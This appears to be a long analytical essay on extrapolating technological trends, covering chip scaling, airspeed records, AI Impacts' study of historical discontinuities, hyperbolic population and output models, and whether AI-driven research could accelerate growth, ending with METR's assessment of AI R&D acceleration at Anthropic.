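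Moore's law is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation in general because the chip industry organised itself around keeping it going, and most trends have no such support. But the industry's roadmap also forecast clock speeds, and that forecast was wrong. The 2005 edition predicted more than 12 gigahertz by 2009, and the 2007 edition cut the figure drastically, to about what Intel and others were then producing. The companies had the same motive to raise clock speeds as to keep Moore's law going. Coordination helped where engineers had a workable next step, but it could not get them past the problem of current leaking through transistors.

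The 2005 forecast looks worse because people in the field already knew about the problem. That same year, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reported that voltages had barely fallen over the latest generations and that clock speeds had recently stopped rising faster than transistor speeds. It added that Dennard's own paper had pointed out the limit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says instead that Dennard's paper ignored leakage. Horowitz and colleagues are more convincing, because they identify the quantity that Dennard said would not scale. Either way, before the official forecast reflected the problem, engineers could explain why clock speeds had to level off, though predicting the year would have been much harder.

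### The price of each doubling

Transistor density kept doubling, but Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In their framework, the research staff of the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry expected every two years.

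The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports researchers' earlier estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year. To offset that decline, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years, during which chip density doubles about five times.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did. If that takes 25 times as many researchers, the figure *Must-Read* uses, each researcher adds far more density than before. This is the dispute about vertical axes again, and both descriptions of the data are correct. For someone extending an exponential, though, the percentage growth rate matters, and keeping it steady took more and more researchers.

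Sales to customers funded the research that made chips better, and better chips sold in larger numbers. The National Academies' *Computer and Semiconductor Technology Trends and Implications* notes that Moore's law depends on revenues large enough to fund the research behind the next generation.

### Aircraft

Nobody found a comparable source of money for faster aircraft. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about people who call the end of a trend too early, attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four technologies, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. Propeller aircraft had reached 755 kilometres per hour by 1939. Propellers lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, so going much faster required a different engine. A British jet reached 975 kilometres per hour in 1945, and an American one reached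 3,331 in 1965. In 1976 the Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current record of 3,530.

If a forecaster in 1965 had extended the jet-age trend, in which the airspeed record rose by about 6.3 percent a year, she would have predicted a record of 6,500 kilometres per hour for 1976, nearly twice the actual figure. Her prediction for 2025 would have been about 130,000, more than three times the speed a spacecraft needs to escape Earth's gravity. She had twenty years of data, and the trend had continued despite considerable pessimism about the "sound barrier".

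According to the essay, the last technology, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and governments and markets lacked the will to develop anything better. The second claim is more persuasive. The X-15, an American rocket-powered research plane, had already flown at over 7,200 kilometres per hour in 1967. It was launched from a bomber in mid-air, so it doesn't count towards the record for aircraft that take off by themselves, but it shows that much higher speeds were physically possible. The reason to pay for them had gone, because missiles could reach fast, high-flying aircraft and satellites could photograph a country without putting a pilot at risk.

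Airliner speeds levelled off much earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at around 900 kilometres per hour, as most long-distance airliners do today. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so it is economical to cruise just below it. Manufacturers still improved airliners' fuel use, range and size for decades afterwards.

Governments tried to continue the rise in airliner speed by funding supersonic aircraft. Britain and France built Concorde, the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, and the United States paid Boeing to develop a larger airliner. Congress ended Boeing's funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 against it after a campaign over cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out supersonic routes between its coasts.

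Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about twice the speed of sound. It carried around 100 people and burned roughly as much fuel across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many people. Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with 14 aircraft between them. Taxpayers had covered the cost of development, and no manufacturer built a successor.

### What could people have foreseen?

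Three kinds of cause are mixed together in these cases, and they differ in how well anyone could have predicted them.

Physical limits were the easiest to foresee. Engineers understood current leakage in chips, the loss of propeller efficiency as blade tips neared the speed of sound, and supersonic drag before each ended a trend. They could still misjudge when a limit would take effect or miss a way round it, as people did when they expected jets to struggle to pass the speed of sound.

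Demand was harder to predict, though not impossible. An economist in the 1960s could have compared the fuel cost per passenger with what travellers would pay to save three or four hours, but could not easily have known that satellites would take over so much of the work of spy planes.

The vote in Congress was too close to forecast with confidence, but it probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Britain and France kept funding Concorde and ended up with 14 aircraft in service and no successor. Boeing's airliner was meant to be larger and faster, and might have done better, but it would have faced the same drag and the same objections to noise. Someone who had correctly assessed the economics could have ignored the vote and still been roughly right about airliner speeds in 2000.

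### Chains of S-curves

A long exponential trend is often a series of S-curves, each taking over as the previous one levels off. The National Research Council traces computing from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. The industry changed technology again in the 1980s, when chips were getting too hot, by adopting CMOS, a type of integrated circuit that draws almost no power except while switching.

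Horowitz and colleagues point out that CMOS dated from 1963, so it had been available for about twenty years when the industry needed a replacement. In 2004 the industry had no comparable option, because many of the proposed successors also controlled electrons with an energy barrier and would leak for the same reason. This suggests that anyone extending a trend should check whether the next technology already works somewhere and whether anybody has a reason to pay for its development. CMOS met both conditions, while rocket planes worked but had no paying customers.

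*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a rule for people who can't carry out such a check. Under Lindy's law, a trend of unknown cause should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the essay's version, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of running for at least t more years. The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The trend therefore has a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years and a 64 percent chance of lasting at least another four, to 2030.

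Lindy's law assumes that the forecaster is observing a trend at a random point in its life and knows nothing else about it. In 2002, single-processor performance had been improving for 16 years, so the law would have given the trend an 89 percent chance of lasting two more. Horowitz's colleagues in the industry could already see that voltages were no longer falling. One failure doesn't refute a probability, but it suggests that Lindy's law is a poor substitute for examining a trend's causes when they are known, as many are for the inputs to AI.

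### What AI's growth costs

AI progress also looks like a chain. Developers first improved language models by training larger ones on more text. From 2024 they made large gains by training models through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and by letting them work longer on each problem. All of this takes computing power, or compute, and the amount used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year. Chips have improved much more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more of them and running them for longer.

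Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the $410 billion of the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Some of that pays for things other than AI. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, took in $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026.

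These rates cannot last long. If investment by the four companies kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would reach about $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the United States now produces in a year. If the largest data centre's power needs doubled every year, they would reach about 15 gigawatts in 2030, more than New York City uses on its hottest days. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, which could hold growth back even if investors were willing to keep spending.

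Revenue could postpone the slowdown, and it has grown very fast. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion the same month. Together these are about a seventh of what the four large companies planned to invest. Like chip makers before them, AI firms can close some of this gap if sales keep multiplying, but the size of the economy limits sales too. Growth in compute therefore seems very likely to slow by around 2030, and it could slow sooner if investors lose patience or if companies hold back for safety reasons, as some briefly did in 2026.

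If spending stopped growing but each dollar bought 35 percent more computing every year, compute would grow more slowly but still quadruple in under five years, compared with one year now.

People who expect fast progress to continue reply that better algorithms can replace extra hardware. Researchers have been cutting the compute needed for the same performance roughly threefold a year. Multiplying compute growth by this efficiency gain gives the growth in "effective compute", which on these figures is twelvefold a year. The next table shows how long the same twelvefold gain would take if hardware growth slowed, first with efficiency improving as before and then with efficiency gains slowing too. The slower rates are illustrative assumptions.

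| Growth in compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time for a twelvefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 1 year |
| 1.35× | 3× | 4× | 1.8 years |
| 1.35× | 1.5× | 2× | 3.5 years |

If efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, the reply is at least half right, because progress slows by less than a factor of two, which an outsider might hardly notice. But the two rates are probably connected. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, many of which need a lot of compute, and an idea that saves compute in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. Slower hardware growth would then slow improvements in algorithms too, and the last row of the table would be closer to the truth.

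Chips give another reason for doubt. Chipmakers sustained a doubling every two years by doubling their research effort about every ten years, which a growing industry could afford for half a century. AI companies have been expanding their research staff much faster, and the supply of people who can do the work is limited. Unless AI systems take over a large share of the research, a shortage of researchers will limit efficiency gains not long after money and power limit hardware.

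## Sudden jumps in 37 technological trends

A trend can also jump ahead of every forecast. In 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT for its weight, but by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for other discontinuities from 2015 to 2020 to learn whether AI might produce one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the group found ten events that each moved some measure forward by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. These events show that such jumps happen, but because the group went looking for them, its counts don't show how often an ordinary trend jumps.

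### Converting a jump into years

To find sudden jumps, researchers at AI Impacts asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They found around ninety candidates, about fifty of which they had not finished investigating (AI Impacts, 2019). For each case they investigated, they chose one or more measures, such as the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected historical data.

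The size of a jump is the progress since the previous data point, expressed in years at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier progress per year − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. In its example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units are 100 years of progress made in 5 years, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the researchers did the same calculation with logarithms. If a record stands for a century and somebody then makes a century's progress at once, the jump is zero.

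AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years and moderate if it was worth 10 to 100. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation. This subjective test removed most of the candidates. Of the 88 measured jumps of ten years or more, 20 were robust, including 14 of the 39 large jumps.

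One event can cause jumps in several trends, and those 14 came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Grace counts 37 trends at the start of her summary and 38 at the end. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

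### A superconductor, a bomb and a telegraph cable

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911 the highest such temperature rose slowly, and theorists thought the limit was about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). A new ceramic reached 35 kelvin in 1986, and a related one reached 93 the next year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate at 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin rise would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so it put progress about 140 years ahead of the trend. Progress afterwards averaged 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the earlier rate, so the discontinuity also began a faster trend (a structural break).

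For explosives, the researchers treated progress as exponential. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as effective as TNT to nearly twice as effective, or two doublings. Reaching the effectiveness of nuclear weapons, about 4,500 times that of TNT, takes another eleven. At 500 years per doubling, the jump represents about 5,600 years of progress. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates around 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend, so fitting a different line would not remove the jump.

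The jump does disappear if the measure is cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The same energy from one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the full cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were initially cheaper for the same energy.

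The first transatlantic telegraph cable raises a similar problem. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and failed within weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* values it at 2,085 years of progress, and the better cable of 1866 at another 1,335. Those figures are for a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. And on a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. (A note on that page warns of uncorrected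 errors, though it says the conclusion probably survives them.)

The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter as much as the measure. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships that the researchers used to establish the trend had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted the past better than the exponential but failed almost immediately afterwards, as by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

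### Thresholds

Some jumps happened because a steadily improving technology became able to do something new. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft then improved much faster than ships, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until an aircraft could fly 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

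The same pattern appeared with missiles in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace argues that people could have predicted this by watching rocket speeds climb towards the necessary level. She makes the argument with hindsight, but it is useful because a forecaster who follows only the current record-holder will miss a rival that is improving faster from a lower starting point.

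Other jumps depended more on what somebody wanted than on what had become possible. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, far above the earlier record, but it was inaccurate, carried little explosive and wore out its barrels. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Engineers might have been able to build such a gun years earlier if anyone had wanted one.

### Famous inventions that were not jumps

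Several celebrated inventions produced little or no clear jump in the data. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. This was an enormous change in the long run, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish any immediate jump from noise in a series with one point every fifty or hundred years.

Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. The steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely, and the drug it replaced already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are poor, and two obscure earlier machines may have been bigger advances.

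The group also looked at AI. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though it persuaded much of the field to adopt the approach behind today's systems. That estimate is uncertain because the contest had only two earlier years of results.

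### Why the counts are not a base rate

Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump. This 32 percent share is not an estimate of the chance of such a jump in AI, because the researchers picked cases that looked abrupt, which inflates the share. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is approximate because the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

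Even without this bias, the same data would support very different forecasts. Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which suggests a chance of around 1 percent per trend in any decade. But they accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. If jumps depend on how much progress people make rather than on how many years pass, they should come sooner in a fast-moving field. The investigation doesn't establish whether it is better to measure the rate of jumps by years or by progress.

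Comparisons within the sample are more informative, although selection could distort them too. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's main purpose from measures of a feature, such as the size of a ship. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, but in none of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job. A likely reason, given in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for ways to improve a measure they care a lot about, and there are plenty of small improvements to find. Six trends is a small sample, but the result agrees with the smooth trend in the cost of explosives.

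Jumps also tended to come with changes in the growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should seriously consider that the old rate may no longer hold. But a jump doesn't guarantee further progress. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

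### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The investigation became evidence in a long argument between two researchers who both expect AI to transform the world. One of them, Paul Christiano, expects the change to be gradual, though very fast by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. He thinks history strongly supports this view, with nuclear weapons as the main exception.

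Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that bridge lengths and ship sizes are irrelevant to predicting AI progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he objects that progress looks gradual only once someone knows which measure to plot. For example, the Wright brothers' machine flew when earlier machines had not. Historians can fit that flight into a smooth story about transport, but people at the time could not have used the story to predict it.

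The history of flight offers some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano can point out that the first aeroplane was slow, short-ranged and of little economic use, and that it took another 16 years of work before an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop. Yudkowsky can reply that somebody plotting the speed of Atlantic crossings would have seen no sign of the change until 1919. But anyone who thought to look elsewhere could have seen that aircraft were improving.

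Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for Christiano's view than the cost figures suggest. Explosive power per dollar may well have been continuous, but it was a poor guide to what happened once a single aircraft could destroy a city. Smooth progress on a measure that buyers care about does not guarantee smooth consequences. Grace explains that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy is about a pile of uranium, which goes quickly from inert to highly reactive as people add material. Comparing bombs with TNT doesn't test his claim, which is about a process that starts to feed itself, as AI research might if AI did most of it.

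On balance, the record favours Christiano's view as a starting point for measures that many people are already working hard to improve. But the record is weak evidence, and a good account of how intelligence works could outweigh it. Similarly, a physicist in 1940 who understood fission would have been right to ignore the history of gunpowder.

### Has AI jumped?

The same arithmetic works for recent AI. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the leading edge of its Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 162 in April 2026 to 167 in September, and the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point rise takes about 0.36 years, which is about how much time had passed, so the jump is zero. If the true earlier rate had been only 10 points a year, the jump would have been about seven weeks of progress.

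This is good evidence that AI capability as a whole did not leap ahead in those months, though a leap in one skill might not show up in an index that combines many benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence that nothing alarming happened, because AI Impacts' thresholds are poorly suited to a fast trend. A ten-year jump on this index would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a measure that doubles every six months, a ten-year jump would be a millionfold increase. A one-year jump would not count as moderate, but it could leave the people who check AI systems a year behind in their preparations.

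Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks far more dramatic. The benchmark is a set of interactive puzzle environments that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026, and humans can solve all of them. The best AI score at release was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September using the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model attempts the puzzles. On the same day, a harness that used features designed by OpenAI raised Astra's score by 37 points to 99.9 percent.

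For the rise from March to July, the formula gives no answer, because there was no earlier rate to divide by. For the rise from July to September there is a rate, based on just two points, and the answer depends on the scale:

| Scale | July–September gain, in months at the March–July rate | Months elapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3 months ahead |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 months behind |
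| Logarithm of the odds (share solved divided by share unsolved) | 1.2 | 1.3 | about on trend |

The odds are the most natural choice for a score that has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, but two points are too few to establish that progress on this scale was ever steady. In percentage points, even a perfect score in September would have been only about eight months ahead of the trend, so the test could not have registered a ten-year jump.

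A score like this can also rise sharply while ability improves steadily. If most of the puzzles are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them until it nears the required level, and soon afterwards it will solve nearly all of them. Similarly, aircraft went from irrelevant to record-breaking once they had the range to cross the Atlantic.

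## World population and output: growth that fed on itself

For most of recorded history, the world's population grew faster the larger it became. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to this acceleration that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.2 billion people are alive. The forecast failed because the feedback that had driven the growth broke down. Some researchers think AI could restore a similar feedback, in research or in the whole economy.

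### The 1960 forecast

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve that fitted them best was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The number 2026.87 is 13 November 2026 written as a decimal, and it came with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. This is almost exactly the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth.

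The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 percent. The three researchers also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins compare the earlier forecasts with the 1960 forecast, not with anything that happened, so they don't show that the formula predicted correctly.

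The next table gives the formula's value for the middle of each year beside modern estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For about three decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a check of the forecast in *Science*, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date.

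Yet the trend had already broken. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and had slowed to about 1.8 percent by 1987, when the formula predicted a rate of 2.5 percent and rising. The population was larger than the formula predicted only because it had grown so fast earlier. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the break about twenty years before it showed in the totals.

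*End of the world in 2026?* dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000 and suggests that the model failed because it ignored finite resources. That explanation is doubtful, since food production per person rose over the period and growth slowed because people had fewer children. The page also makes the useful point that a version of the formula with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100 rather than 2026, fits reasonably well too.

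### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation of the acceleration. A population twice as large should have about twice as many inventors, and each invention benefits twice as many people because everyone can use an idea at once. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, because the population grew until average income fell back to near subsistence.

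A simplified version of his model needs only two equations. Let L be the population and A the level of technology:

L = m·A (technology determines how many people the land can feed)

growth of A per year = δ·L·A (each person adds a fixed small percentage to technology)

Since L is proportional to A, the two grow at the same percentage rate, which gives

growth of L per year = δ·L²

This is the hyperbolic pattern. In Kremer's data, which went back to one million BC, each additional billion people was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in annual population growth. The 1960 formula implies nearly the same increase.

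Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, larger regions should have developed better technology and so become more densely populated. By 1500, there were about 4.9 people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa combined, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This order fits the theory, but there were only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

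The feedback ended because the first equation stopped holding. As people became richer, healthier and better educated, they had fewer children, so better technology no longer produced a proportionally larger population. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed cutting family size to just above two children, but thought a mechanism for doing this would be extraordinarily hard to set up. Birth rates fell almost that far without any worldwide mechanism, although some governments, especially China's, used coercion.

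If the population stops growing, the second equation gives steady exponential growth in technology instead of acceleration. Growth is slower still if ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

### Growth modes and a forecast for 2047

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history differently in 2000. He divided world output over two million years into three exponential modes, with doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. (The figure for industry is the rate his model assigns to that mode alone. Actual world output has taken about twenty years to double in recent decades.)

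Hanson tentatively suggested that another growth mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. The doubling time would be nine to sixteen days if the change were as large as one of the earlier two. But two changes are very little evidence about the size of a third, and even less about its date.

In 2020 David Roodman, then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In half of the model's simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods and could explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast of infinite output. The model also had trouble with the recent past, since an economy on course to reach infinity by 2047 should already be growing faster than the current rate of roughly 3 percent a year.

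### Are the early figures good enough?

The philosopher and AI researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged this work in 2020. He objected that researchers had fitted curves to population figures from before about 1500 as if they were measurements, when most are close to guesses. He also argued that much of the evidence for a hyperbola comes from the Industrial Revolution. Without the past few centuries, the data give little sign that growth rose steadily with population. Growth might have been roughly flat for thousands of years and then jumped for reasons specific to industry.

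A simple calculation supports him on the data. The United States Census Bureau has collected published estimates of past world population, which range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. Growth therefore averaged between 0.03 and 0.06 percent a year before AD 1, and between 0.004 and 0.08 percent over the next 1,500 years. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise, but these estimates allow anything from a fall of over nine-tenths to more than a doubling between the two periods.

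The tests by Kremer, Hanson and Roodman aren't independent of one another either, because historians have few direct records of ancient output and mostly estimate it by multiplying guesses about population by a per-person income near subsistence.

Defenders of the feedback reply that no plausible error in the early figures removes the acceleration over the whole period. Hunter-gatherer societies grew far more slowly than farming societies, and farming societies more slowly than industrial ones. A noisy feedback process would also produce long flat stretches and sudden spurts, so a thousand years of flat growth doesn't refute the feedback. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions doesn't depend on figures for world population before 1500.

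These replies support the general claim that growth can accelerate enormously, but not the predicted dates. Garfinkel is right that we can't tell from the early data whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or came in a few separate jumps. If it followed a smooth hyperbola, an explosion was due about now unless something prevented it. If it came in jumps, the next one depends on whether anybody invents something comparable to farming or steam power.

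### Could AI restore the feedback?

Money can't produce human researchers quickly, because a child takes more than twenty years to become a scientist. Rich countries also have fewer children than poor ones. But if an AI system could do a researcher's job, a company could add another researcher by buying more chips. The AI researchers' ideas would raise output, which would pay for more chips, so growth could feed on itself again.

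Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, examined this argument in 2021 and defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent world rate. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, judged explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was warranted.

A smaller feedback loop might start first inside AI companies, if AI improves the software used to make AI. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

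| r | Effort needed for the next doubling | Research capacity | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as much | 0.7 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much | the same |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as much | 2 times as long |

If this value is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. AI still speeds up research if the value is below 1, but the effect fades. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a value of about 5 for the density of computer chips and about a third for the American economy. Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1, and nobody has good enough data to tell which side is correct.

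Even a value above 1 may not be enough, because the values in the table apply only if AI does everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a paper on AI and growth that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can hold back the rest. If a project consists of ten equal tasks and AI does nine of them instantly, the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in those nine will help. Physical work has many such limits. Doctors have to wait to see whether a drug works, and builders need years to finish a power station.

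Human attention may be the scarce resource inside an AI company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu tells Patel that he dislikes the idea of an intelligence explosion for a related reason. He compares the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities also mattered. He still expects explosive economic growth, but from many changes at once.

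Optimists about growth reply that AI could take over the remaining tasks one by one, including physical work once robots are good enough. That seems right in the long run, but the timing would then depend on the slowest important task. So far there is little sign of the broad feedback. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only a small effect of AI on American productivity growth and traces the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

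### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence on the smaller feedback. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. According to long extracts on the blog thezvi, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

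METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). AP reports that this is as much progress in one year as Anthropic had made in the previous two.

The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Someone with only the public models could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's earlier figures supported that argument, with Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend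 line and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, only 1 point above it.

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration, though compute may still contribute to progress. Its researchers guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If this means that AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

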